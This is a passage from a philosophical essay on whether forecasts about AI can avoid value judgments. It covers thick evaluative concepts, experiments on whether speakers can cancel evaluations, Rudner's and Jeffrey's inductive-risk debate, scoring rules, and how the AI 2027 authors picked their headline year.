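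The English philosopher R. M. Hare replied that the same reasoning gives absurd results with words that express values we reject. Hare used racial slurs as examples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia uses "lewd". If an overt sexual display is lewd by definition, and whatever is lewd is bad in some way, then anyone who notices such a display has to disapprove of it, but many people don't. Foot's answer is that a word can apply even if people refuse to use it, just as a dried plum is a prune whatever people call it. That may show that the display is lewd, but then calling it lewd cannot condemn it in a way that everyone has to accept.

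Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He thought that the world guides our use of these concepts and that they guide our actions in turn. Whether a guard was cruel, for example, depends on what the guard did, and the cruelty often gives someone a reason to step in. Williams also thought that such concepts have a point only within a particular outlook. Industriousness seems to be a virtue only to people with something like the Protestant work ethic. A long-range forecast may therefore rely on an outlook that people no longer hold by the forecast date. If someone predicts in 2026 that AI will make people idle by 2060, people in 2060 might agree that the working week has fallen to five hours but not call that idleness.

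John McDowell gave the main argument that people can't use a word like "cruel" correctly without understanding the evaluation it expresses. Suppose "cruel" meant some neutral description plus disapproval. Then an outsider who knew only the description could pick out exactly the acts we call cruel, including new cases, without understanding why anyone objects to them. McDowell thought no outsider could do this, and concluded that there is no such description.

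It is hard to find a purely descriptive equivalent of "cruel". "Causing severe pain" covers a surgeon operating without anaesthetic. If we add "and not for the victim's benefit", the description still covers a boxer. If we add "and enjoying it", it leaves out a jailer who lets prisoners freeze because fetching blankets is too much trouble. We make each revision by asking which acts deserve condemnation. Putnam (2004) used the same example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*. The Mises Review quotes his objection that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using that word or a synonym.

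Failing to find a description does not prove that none exists. A bigger gap in the argument is that McDowell's outsider has to enter into the insiders' outlook, at least in imagination, but does not have to share it. An atheist can learn what believers count as blasphemous and use that knowledge to forecast that they will call an AI system's sermons blasphemous, without making that judgment. The argument works only when forecasters use the word in their own voice, as in "the sermons will be blasphemous".

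### Putnam, Sen and Reiss on economics

*Value-free economics?*, an essay on a book by Putnam and the economist Vivian Walsh, describes how Putnam took the argument into economics, drawing on the work of the economist Amartya Sen. Sen judges how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of core capabilities, and making such a list requires a view about what matters in a human life.

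AI tutors might teach millions of people to read while AI surveillance frightens them out of taking part in politics. A forecaster can predict both changes without weighing them against each other. But to predict that people will be better off in Sen's sense, the forecaster has to decide how much literacy is worth compared with political freedom. This supports Putnam's view for the overall forecast, but not for the two separate ones.

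Two other parts of the case are weaker. Walsh and Putnam think it absurd for economists to answer "it depends on what you value" when someone asks whether famine is worse than having enough food. Robbins could reply that economists can report the deaths and leave everyone to draw the same conclusion. The example shows that nearly everyone shares a value, but economists don't need that value to count the dead. Sen argued in "Rational Fools" that people act on commitments to other people, groups and political ideas, not just on a single ranking of preferences. An economist can make this claim about other people's values without sharing any of them.

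Putnam and Walsh accept that there are facts and values, but they reject a dichotomy in which every statement belongs neatly to one or the other. They think people can argue rationally about values, so they would not regard an evaluation in a forecast as a flaw.

Julian Reiss argues more broadly, in *Fact-value entanglement in positive economics* (2017), that people cannot make factual judgments independently of value judgments. He finds the two entangled when economists develop theories, form concepts, build models, and test and accept hypotheses. In *In Defense of Alternative Facts* (2018), he gives the example "The current inflation rate is 2%", which he says nobody can establish without judging what is desirable.

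Suppose food prices rise by 6% and the price of electronics falls by 2%. A household that splits its spending equally between them faces inflation of 2%. A poorer household that spends 80% on food faces 4.4%, and a richer one that spends 20% on food faces −0.4%. To report a single rate, a statistician has to decide whose costs to track, and that depends partly on whose costs matter for the purpose. But whether the price of a particular basket rose by 2% doesn't depend on whose costs matter. Reiss's argument is therefore stronger if "the inflation rate" means the change in what it costs people to live well than if it is only the name of an index.

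Some economists and philosophers accept part of this view. In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, Mongin separates evaluative statements from value judgments proper. He rejects both the claim that normative economics is illegitimate and the claim that values pervade the social sciences.

### Alexandrova's mixed claims

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova tries to avoid the dispute about what words mean. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, she calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, political, aesthetic or prudential judgment (a prudential judgment is about what is good for a person). "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed, because researchers cannot measure well-being until they have decided what it is.

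Psychologists define well-being in three main ways: as having more pleasant than unpleasant emotions, as being satisfied with one's life, or as flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional well-being. A forecast that AI will make people better off by making them richer could therefore be right on one definition and wrong on another.

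This does not let forecasters get whatever result they like. A definition rules out some findings but leaves others open. A questionnaire about life satisfaction will never identify a constant complainer whose life is going well, but it doesn't settle in advance whether commuters are less satisfied than other people. Alexandrova is willing to call a mixed claim impartial if values play no further part once researchers have settled their measures, methods and standard of proof. A mixed forecast can still turn out to be false, even if its author wants it to be true.

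The obvious way to remove the value judgment is to make the claim conditional. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel distinguished appraising something, which means judging it by a standard one endorses, from estimating how far it meets a standard that someone else may or may not endorse. A forecaster following Nagel would write, "If well-being is satisfaction with life, AI companions will lower it."

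Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which definitions follow the "if". Researchers can't settle this by adopting their community's beliefs, because communities disagree. They can't cover every definition either, because there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God. Leaving the choice to philosophers or voters wouldn't be enough, because similar choices come up throughout the research. For example, researchers who see divorce as a transformation, and not only a loss, have a reason to study how people cope years later as well as how lonely they are in the first months. Scientists also learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions.

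Forecasters can partly answer this objection by making three conditional forecasts, one for each main definition. These would tell most readers what they want to know, and choosing the three definitions is much like choosing a topic. Defenders of the value-free ideal already accept that people choose topics based on their values. The choices that come up during the research are harder to deal with. For example, a forecaster may have to decide whether users' satisfaction counts when an AI companion produces it through flattery. The forecaster can add a condition for that case, another for children, and another for people who have forgotten what they used to enjoy. Each condition keeps the forecast neutral, but the forecast soon becomes too long to use.

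Alexandrova would keep mixed claims and guard against two dangers. Scientists may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they hold one. As an example of not noticing, she cites a UK Treasury economist who said, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" She proposes three rules:

- Researchers should find and state the value judgments in their measures.
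- They should check whether the result holds on the rival definitions.
- If it does not, they should let the relevant parties deliberate about which definition to use.

Alexandrova's model for deliberation is an inquiry between 2010 and 2012 in which the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public to comment on proposed measures of national well-being. The final measure combined happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning with indicators such as life expectancy and education. She would go further and bring together scholars, the researchers who collect the data, policy makers and a representative sample of the people affected. She admits that this would be expensive and might not work.

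AI forecasters could adopt the check on rival definitions fairly easily. If they expect mass unemployment to reduce pleasant feelings, satisfaction and flourishing alike, they do not need to settle what well-being is. Deliberation suits them less well, because a panel can make a definition legitimate without making it correct, and because many of the people a forecast for 2060 concerns are not yet born. Davis (2024), in *Economics as a Normative Discipline*, shares Alexandrova's hope that a value-laden discipline can still be objective.

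### Splitting the word in two

Hare thought that thick words such as "selfish" have a descriptive meaning and an evaluative one, and that the descriptive meaning is more firmly attached. If free-market advocates began to use "selfish" as praise, we would still understand them, but if they used it for generous acts, we would think they had made a mistake. On this view, a forecaster can use a thick word to describe something without also evaluating it.

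Simon Blackburn argued that people need to be able to separate description from evaluation in order to criticise others. In his example, men who call adult women "cute" are admiring an infantile, unthreatening manner. To object to the admiration, a critic has to be able to describe the manner without admiring it. Blackburn also pointed out that the same word can praise or criticise, depending on the context. "Frugal" is usually praise, but it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to offer hospitality.

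To answer McDowell, however, Hare and Blackburn must show more than that a word has some descriptive content. They need a description that applies to the same cases as the word. Even with "selfish", it is unclear how far people have to put their own interests first for the word to apply. Taking a benefit may not be selfish if two other people could have had it, but may be if seven could. To say where the line falls, we seem to need a view about when putting yourself first is bad.

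Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka accept this but still think the two parts are separate. In *From Thick to Thin* (2009), they look for ways to explain thick concepts with a few thin ones, such as "good". On their analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that it has features, of a kind that distributions have, that make any distribution with them good. The word does not specify which features these are. Calling an act "courageous" means saying that the agent accepts harm or risk for the sake of greater goods, and that this makes the act good. So an outsider cannot tell which acts are courageous without knowing which goals are good.

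Elstein and Hurka's analysis is a strong reply to the claim that thick concepts are indivisible, but it helps much less if a forecaster wants to predict that AI companies will share their profits justly. On their analysis, nobody can check that forecast without deciding what makes a distribution good. The forecaster can use the analysis to identify exactly where the value judgment is, but the judgment is still necessary.

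The view of Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford entry, is more helpful to forecasters. He thinks that people who call a show lewd normally convey that it is bad in some way, but that they convey this as background, through how people usually talk, and that the badness is not part of what makes the sentence true. One piece of evidence is that speakers can set the evaluation aside. Someone who enjoyed a carnival might complain, "It just wasn't lewd. I hope it'll be lewd next year." If badness were part of the meaning of "lewd", this should sound incoherent, but to many people it doesn't.

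If Väyrynen is right, a forecast with a thick word in it can be true or false on purely descriptive grounds, and people who disagree about values could still agree on its score. But his evidence suggests that forecasters will find it hard to avoid conveying the evaluation. People who object to the idea of chastity avoid saying that Isolde is chaste, isn't chaste or might be chaste. They also avoid asking whether she is and saying what follows if she is. Forecasters work almost entirely with questions, probabilities and conditionals, so someone who asks whether AI will make teenagers less chaste, or gives it a 20% chance, seems to approve of chastity.

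### Whether speakers can take the evaluation back

Experiments give some evidence about where the evaluation comes from. Speakers can usually withdraw something they only hinted at. For example, someone who says they ate some of the cookies suggests that they left a few, but can add that they may have eaten them all. Someone who calls a thing a couch, however, can't then deny that it is furniture, because being furniture is part of what the word means.

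In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) tested which of these cases thick words resemble. They recruited 868 English speakers online and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a check that they understood contradiction. Each participant read sentences such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy" and rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). The study covered six negative words, including "cruel" and "selfish", and six positive ones, including "honest" and "generous".

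| What the speaker takes back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning (a couch is furniture) | 7.33 |
| Evaluation in a negative word about behaviour | 7.29 |
| Evaluation in a negative word about character | 7.21 |
| Evaluation in a positive word about character | 6.22 |
| Evaluation in a positive word about behaviour | 5.98 |
| A hint that works in most contexts ("some" suggests "not all") | 3.04 |
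| A hint that depends on the situation (good value, so let's buy it) | 2.70 |

The evaluations were much closer to word meaning than to hints. This counts against the idea that people merely hint at them, but it does not refute Väyrynen. The Stanford entry grants that it sounds odd to call an act cruel and "not bad in any way". Väyrynen relies more on sentences in which the speaker sets the evaluation aside less directly, as with the carnival, and the experiment included none of these. Willemsen and Reuter also left out the words that give his view the most support, those tied to religion or sexual morality, whose values many people reject.

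Scores for individual words varied around the averages. For behaviour, "cruel" scored 8.05 and "honest" only 5.12. Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people can easily think of someone who is too honest, or that they are stricter about negative words because these can damage a reputation.

*Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) tested a more explicit disclaimer on 700 people. The speaker used a word, denied saying anything positive or negative, and added, "I mean this in a fully neutral way." Negative thick words again scored clearly above the midpoint of 5. Positive thick words averaged 4.90, but few ratings were near the middle and the most common were 1 and 9, so people disagreed sharply about whether anyone can call an act generous and be neutral. The researchers' explanation is that we expect a minimum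 of decency from each other, so we can call someone honest and mean only that they did what anyone should.

The difference between positive and negative thick words may not be real. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) compared the two in English, Dutch and Italian and found no reliable difference. It also found that thick words behave differently from descriptive words that people find equally pleasant or unpleasant. Thick words therefore seem to be a distinct class. A forecaster who writes "I use 'reckless' neutrally" will probably not convince many readers, and would be safer using another word if there is one.

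### Intelligence

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that "intelligence" is a thick concept when people use it for something that comes in degrees. Calling people intelligent both describes what they can do and praises them. Values affect which abilities count. Binet and Simon developed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties, and British schools later used such tests to sort children into longer and shorter courses of study. These purposes helped determine which abilities the testers cared about.

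Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem with a statistical definition of intelligence. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Spearman's g is the hidden factor that accounts for this shared variation. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g covers only the most general level of ability. It doesn't determine how to divide up narrower abilities such as working memory, and some have long worried that g itself varies with the set of tests. Researchers also defend IQ tests by showing that they predict success in activities that people consider important, but this requires someone to decide which activities are important.

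Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, raise the same problem. Their designers choose the tasks and sometimes weight them to produce an overall ranking. Suppose system A scores 90 on programming and 50 on giving medical advice, while system B scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, A wins by 70 to 65. If programming counts for 30% and medical advice for 70%, B wins by 67 to 62, although neither system's abilities have changed.

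A neutral substitute for "AI will be more intelligent than people by 2030" might be "by 2030, an AI system will outscore 99% of adults on each of these 40 tasks". Anyone can check this without admiring the system, and the AI 2027 team, who fear superintelligence, can make this forecast as easily as people who welcome superintelligence. But the substitute no longer suggests that the system will also do well on tasks not on the list, which is most of what people want to know. Forecasters can restore some of that by predicting performance on tasks nobody has seen yet. They still need a reason for choosing those 40 tasks. If they chose them because they best predict whether AI can do AI research, the reason is largely epistemic once the forecaster has decided to ask about AI research. If they chose them because these are the abilities most worth having, the list still depends on a value judgment.

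### Safe

To call a system safe is to say that it does little enough harm, so "safe" includes any evaluation in "harm" and adds a judgment about how much harm is tolerable. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) defines AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The harms it discusses include terrorism, war, hateful content, loss of privacy, overreliance on AI, economic inequality and damage to the environment. These have little in common except that they are bad for someone, as McDowell would expect.

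A forecaster who predicts that AI doctors will be safe by 2032 could instead predict that they will cause fewer than two deaths per million consultations by then. This is much clearer, and regulators can use it whether they would accept one death per million or five. But it leaves out other harms, such as leaked patient records or lasting pain from a wrong diagnosis. The forecaster can add a rate for each of these, but deciding whether a system with fewer deaths and more leaks is safer overall requires a judgment about how bad a leak is compared with a death.

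"Safe" can also be nearly neutral, meaning only that a system has passed certain tests, much as people may call someone honest without praising them. But a company that uses the word this way may mislead customers who take it as a promise that nothing bad will happen.

### Catastrophe

"Catastrophe" may be easier to replace, because many of the events people mean by it are easy to describe. A forecaster could replace "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040" with "between now and 2040, AI will cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period". For this kind of event, the new wording loses almost nothing that matters, since readers don't need to be told that it would be horrific.

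Some words merely name things that people like or dislike. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen separate adjectives that evaluate, such as "courageous", from adjectives that people only associate with something good, such as "sunny". "Mass death" is more like "sunny", because it describes an event that nearly everyone dreads. "Catastrophe" seems also to judge the event to be bad, since it would be odd to say that a catastrophe was not bad in any way.

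The substitute does leave out catastrophes without mass death. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, most people survive and a very small group controls the AI systems. Some readers would call that a catastrophe and others a lucky escape, and a death toll can't show which of them is right. A forecaster could list permanent dictatorship as a separate event, but would then have to decide which other outcomes to list.

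The word "catastrophic" also affects whose concerns receive attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to defining AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems because it marginalizes work on bias and privacy. They think researchers should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. Forecasting only "catastrophic" outcomes treats other harms as less important, or at least less worth forecasting. A forecaster can avoid ranking deaths and privacy violations by predicting each separately.

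### Disempowerment

Forecasters use "disempowerment" to mean that humans lose control over their future, usually to AI systems. They often mean a gradual loss, with no war or coup. The word is close to "autonomy" and "consent", which the philosopher Samuel Scheffler found hard to classify as either thick or thin.

A substitute might be "by 2050, AI systems will make at least 90% of decisions about public budgets, laws and military force". This would cover a military takeover by AI, but also a country whose citizens voted to let AI run the government and review the arrangement every year. Many people would deny that those citizens are disempowered, because they can end the arrangement whenever they like.

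The forecaster can add that humans will be unable to reverse the arrangement. Whether they could is a factual question, although a difficult one. Suppose they could, but only by accepting a 50% fall in income. One reader will say that they are free to reverse it and have chosen to be rich, and another that nobody facing such a loss is free to reverse it. To decide between them, we need a view about how large a loss can be before people no longer have a real choice. The forecaster can avoid taking a side by saying that AI systems will make 90% of these decisions and that taking them back would halve incomes.

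Hanson's rich, retired humans are a similar case. A forecaster can predict their wealth, their legal rights and the chance that ems will seize their property, and Hanson and Caplan could in principle agree on all three. They might still disagree about whether those humans have been disempowered, because the answer depends partly on whether a good life requires a say in how the world is run, or only being comfortable and left alone.

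## The view that uncertainty forces a choice between errors

A forecaster who has replaced "disempowerment" with measurable events still has to say when they will happen, usually on limited evidence. Some philosophers think this step requires value judgments, even if the forecast contains no evaluative words. They appeal to inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

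### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known version in a short paper of 1953, "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments":

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
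4. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner took his examples from quality control in factories. Suppose inspectors test samples from a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates, and conclude that each batch has a 98% chance of being good. Suppose also that throwing away a good batch is a loss of 1 unit, selling bad bearings is a loss of 10, and injecting children with live virus is a loss of 10,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2, from accepting the bearings and 0.98 from rejecting them, so the inspectors should accept them. The expected loss from accepting the vaccine is 200, so they should reject it, although the evidence is equally good in both cases.

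A forecaster who tells a government that AGI will arrive by 2035 is accepting a hypothesis in Rudner's sense. If Rudner is right, the forecaster has to judge how bad it would be if the government relied on that date and it was wrong.

### Jeffrey's reply

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first premise. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave other people to act on them.

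His main reason was that people use the same hypothesis for different decisions. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs to be more confident in the vaccine than a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey. A scientist who accepts or rejects the vaccine for both will serve one of them badly. Using the doctor's stricter standard for everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist instead gives them both the probability, each can make the right decision.

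Jeffrey also compared betting with skating. Someone unsure whether the ice will hold can bet a small amount on it, but a skater can't choose to fall in only part way. Governments are often in the skater's position, since they either pass a law this year or they don't. Forecasters usually aren't, because they can report a 70% chance without acting as if it were 100%.

### The best single date

However, many people ask forecasters for a single date, and we can calculate how the losses from error affect the answer. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving in 2028, 10% in 2031, 25% in 2035 and 30% in 2050. If the published date is too late, people are unprepared when AGI arrives, and the loss is *a* for each year of error. If it is too early, people make expensive changes before they need to, and the loss is *b* for each year.

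Moving the published date one year later adds *a* to the loss if AGI has already arrived by the original date, and reduces the loss by *b* if it hasn't. If *F* is the probability that AGI has arrived, the expected change in loss is *aF* − *b*(1 − *F*). This is negative when *F* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*), so the best date is the first one by which the probability of arrival reaches that value.

| Published date | Probability of arrival by then | Expected cost if *a* = 3, *b* = 1 | Expected cost if *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | Expected cost if *a* = 1, *b* = 3 |
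|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 35% | **8.65** | 8.65 | 25.95 |
| 2031 | 45% | 9.85 | 7.75 | 21.15 |
| 2035 | 70% | 13.05 | **7.35** | 16.35 |
| 2050 | 100% | 40.05 | 13.35 | **13.35** |

For example, a forecaster who publishes a forecast of 2035 has a 35% chance of being seven years too late, a 10% chance of being four years too late and a 30% chance of being 15 years too early. If a year too late counts as much as a year too early, the expected error is 2.45 + 0.4 + 4.5, or 7.35 years.

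If lateness is three times as bad as earliness, the threshold is 25% and the best date is 2028. If lateness is one and a half times as bad, the best date is 2031. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the best date is 2035. If earliness is three times as bad as lateness, the threshold is 75% and the best date is 2050. Forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore publish dates 22 years apart without any of them making a mistake.

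Treating the two errors as equally bad is also a value judgment. It leads to the median, the date by which there is a 50% chance of arrival. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the best date is the mean, in the second half of 2036. If only an exactly correct date counts, the best date is the mode, 2028.

A forecaster can still write "my median is 2035" without judging which error would be worse, because this only describes the forecaster's beliefs. Presenting one date as the date to plan for does require that judgment.

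### Rewarding honest probabilities

Jeffrey's reply works well if forecasters can publish all their probabilities and have a reason to be honest about them. A proper scoring rule gives them that reason, because forecasters expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe.

One such rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected penalty is

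*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*) by choosing a different report, and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only if the report is honest. If the forecaster believes there is a 35% chance that AGI arrives by 2028, reporting 35% gives an expected penalty of 0.2275. Exaggerating to 60% to alarm people raises it to 0.29, and so does playing the chance down to 10%. The formula doesn't include *a* and *b*, which measure how bad each error is, so a forecaster who worries more about late warnings has the same reason to report 35% as one who worries more about false alarms.

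The rule also works for all four dates together if we add up the penalties. The honest distribution has an expected penalty of 0.715, against 1.30 for putting 100% on 2028. Readers can then decide for themselves how bad each error is. A safety regulator who thinks being late is three times as bad as being early should plan for 2028. A medical school deciding when to stop training doctors might think the reverse, and should plan for 2050.

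This defeats much of Rudner's argument. Forecasters who have probabilities and can publish all of them don't need to decide which error is worse.

Advisers cannot always report their uncertainty in full. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that they have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of how they must report their results. Suppose a government form offers only the boxes "unlikely", "possible" and "likely", and defines "unlikely" as below 20%. An adviser whose evidence supports any probability from 15% to 25% has to tick "unlikely" or "possible", and may have no basis for choosing except which mistake would be worse.

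### Whether stating a probability is already a choice

Rudner had anticipated the idea that scientists could simply report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that *p* is the right degree of confidence. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including this kind.

He admitted that this was one of the most serious objections to his view, which needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He also admitted that his view does not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without their probabilities. He thought these problems might defeat his own account, but that they did not answer the objections to Rudner's.

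Jeffrey is right that people can be 35% confident without first accepting that they are, just as they can be tired without first concluding that they are. But a forecaster who publishes 35% has to stop investigating at some point. Another month of work might have moved five percentage points of probability from 2028 to 2031. For a reader who thinks being late is twice as bad as being early, that would make 2031 the best date instead of 2028. Whether the extra month is worthwhile depends partly on what is at stake for such readers.

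This is a weaker role for values than the one Rudner described. The stakes affect how long the forecaster investigates but give no reason to prefer a higher or lower number. In *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, Elliott makes a related distinction between believing a claim and accepting it as a basis for action. He is inclined to let social and ethical values influence only acceptance, but he thinks scientists are almost always accepting claims in order to guide action.

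### Choices made earlier in research

Like Rudner, several philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s questioned whether scientists could keep values out even when justifying their findings, as Douglas recalls in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. In a 2000 paper, Douglas extended the idea of inductive risk to earlier stages of research. She argued, according to Majszak's summary in *Beyond values*, that scientists also risk error when they choose a method, characterise their data and interpret their results.

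Douglas's main example was research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Scientists had to set a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and choose between a model with a safe dose and one in which even tiny doses do some harm. Regulators may shut down useful businesses if scientists overestimate the danger, but the public remains exposed to harmful pollution if they underestimate it.

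AI forecasters face similar choices. The evaluation group METR measures AI systems by the length of the coding tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. AI 2027's original model starts with a task length of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Sixteen doublings would bring the task length to about eight years of human work. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, that will take six years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it will take about three years, and any number of further doublings will fit into the following eight or nine months.

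Jeffrey's reply doesn't apply directly here, because forecasters choose a curve before they have a probability to report. But they can use more than one. The AI 2027 team gave both kinds of curve substantial weight, so their final distribution reflected some of the uncertainty about which is right. They still had to choose the weights, and data on short tasks are little help in predicting which curve will hold for very long ones.

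The starting values matter too. In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated how much AI speeds up programmers, subtracted 1, and assumed the remainder would double at a steady rate. The group was forecasting when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimated that this would happen when AI made programmers 20 times as fast. He also estimated that AI already made them twice as fast and that the doubling time was five months. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months.

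Anthropic employees reported a speed-up of about 4 in a survey, and starting from that figure would cut the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and starting there would extend the wait to about 44 months. Forecasters could cite evidence for either figure, so they could choose 4 if they fear a late warning or 1.04 if they fear a false alarm.

The group says its members did their best not to look at the results while choosing such numbers, though Lifland saw some before setting his. This is a sensible precaution because it makes the forecast harder to steer, but anyone can see that a higher estimate of today's speed-up gives an earlier date. The group also got similar dates from two other methods, one based on METR's task lengths and the other on company revenue. This reduces how much the choice of method could matter, although the same few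 people chose the numbers for all three.

Not every personal judgment depends on values, either. Majszak argues that scientists also rely on intuition and on tacit knowledge, which experts have but can't fully put into words. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, lowered his model's 70% chance of reaching the coding milestone by January 2030 to 60%, because the model seemed too confident and might have left something out. His adjustment was subjective, but it wasn't a value judgment, because the reasons he gave were about accuracy.

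### Betz's defence of hedging

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) separates two conclusions that critics draw from choices like these. Some say that scientists can't avoid value judgments when the evidence doesn't settle which method to use. Betz points out that a scientist could choose by rolling a die, and it is not obvious which values that would express. Douglas argues that scientists should not avoid value judgments, because they are responsible for the consequences of their mistakes. Betz thinks this argument is stronger, and rolling a die would not answer it.

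He replies that scientists don't need to make the choice. They can run the analysis with each model and report the range of results, say that an outcome is possible, or state what follows from a certain assumption. Unlike Jeffrey, he doesn't require them to give probabilities. His example is the guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which distinguishes six states of knowledge. Scientists who barely understand a process should say so, and they should give a full probability distribution only if they know enough to support one.

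Douglas had already objected in 2009 that scientists still have to decide whether their account of the uncertainty is accurate enough. In her view, deciding that some uncertainty is unimportant is "always a moral judgment". Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that Africa is larger than Australia. Some doubt remains even then, but no sensible decision depends on it.

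To test this, consider four statements that a forecaster might make about AGI, from the strongest to the weakest:

- AGI will arrive by 2028.
- AGI has a 35% chance of arriving by 2028.
- Five published models give AGI between a 10% and a 60% chance of arriving by 2028.
- AGI may arrive by 2028, or it may not.

Douglas's objection applies to the statement that the chance is 35%, because another reasonable method might give 20%. It hardly applies to the statement about the five models, which anyone can check by running them. So Betz is right that forecasters can say something without deciding which errors matter most.

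But the regulator who should plan for 2028 only if arrival by then has at least a 25% chance can't decide from a range of 10% to 60%, which includes values on both sides of that threshold. The forecaster could help by saying which models seem more reliable, but that would produce another disputed probability. Someone also had to choose the five models. If a sixth gives 2%, leaving it out makes the range look narrower, even though the statement about the other five is still true. Forecasters can add more models, but they have to stop somewhere, and getting the range right matters more if lives depend on it.

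Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time or knowledge to identify every uncertainty, and that very cautious advice might do harm if policy makers ignore it. Like Menon and Stegenga, he still thinks the value-free ideal is worth pursuing, partly for democratic reasons. His defence works best when a forecaster's readers can use a range and decide for themselves how to respond, and less well when they need a single number.

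### Small probabilities

Forecasts of very unlikely events leave more room for values, because scores and track records do little to constrain them. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an AI disaster next year is 0.1% but reports 1%. The expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.009², or 0.000081. Reporting 60% when the forecaster believes 35% would raise it by more than 700 times as much. But the exaggeration from 0.1% to 1% would change the decision of a minister who would pay for precautions if the risk were at least 0.5%.

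Experience won't quickly correct an estimate of a small risk. If each of 100 independent risks has a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, so a record with no disasters can't show that the forecaster should have said 0.1%. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to check the forecast. A forecaster who thinks that missing a disaster is much worse than a false alarm can therefore round up, perhaps without noticing, and nobody will be able to tell.

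Organisers can choose a scoring rule that penalises such errors more heavily. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the disaster occurs, the forecaster who said 0.1% gets a penalty of 6.9 and the one who said 1% gets 4.6. Their Brier penalties would be almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.980. Both rules reward honesty, so the choice between them gives forecasters no reason to raise or lower their numbers. But it affects who looks like the better forecaster, and an organiser might choose the logarithmic score because dismissing a real danger seems especially bad.

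### The year in the title of AI 2027

Lifland told Daniel Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that they saw it as close to the mode. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 when the scenario came out in April 2025.

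Convenience is part of the explanation. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, when the scenario was nearly finished, and a co-author later wrote online that changing the dates would have taken a lot of work. The co-author also recalled giving some weight to telling people that things could get crazy very soon, but doubted that this had been decisive. This second reason favors an early date because a late warning is worse than an early one, as in Rudner's argument.

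Readers argued about the same trade-off. One said forecasters should lean towards later dates, because the public would dismiss them as idiots if 2027 passed uneventfully. Another replied it could be prudent to warn of a serious risk even if it was less than 50% likely to arrive so soon. They could have agreed on every probability and still disagreed about the title, because the first was more worried about *b* and the second about *a*.

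The co-author thought using the mode was fine as long as it fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the team was open about using it. Under the formula for the best date, the 15th percentile is right for someone who thinks a forecast that is too late is 5.7 times as bad as one that is too early, and the 85th is right for someone who thinks the reverse. The co-author's condition therefore excludes extreme dates but leaves a lot of room for value judgments.

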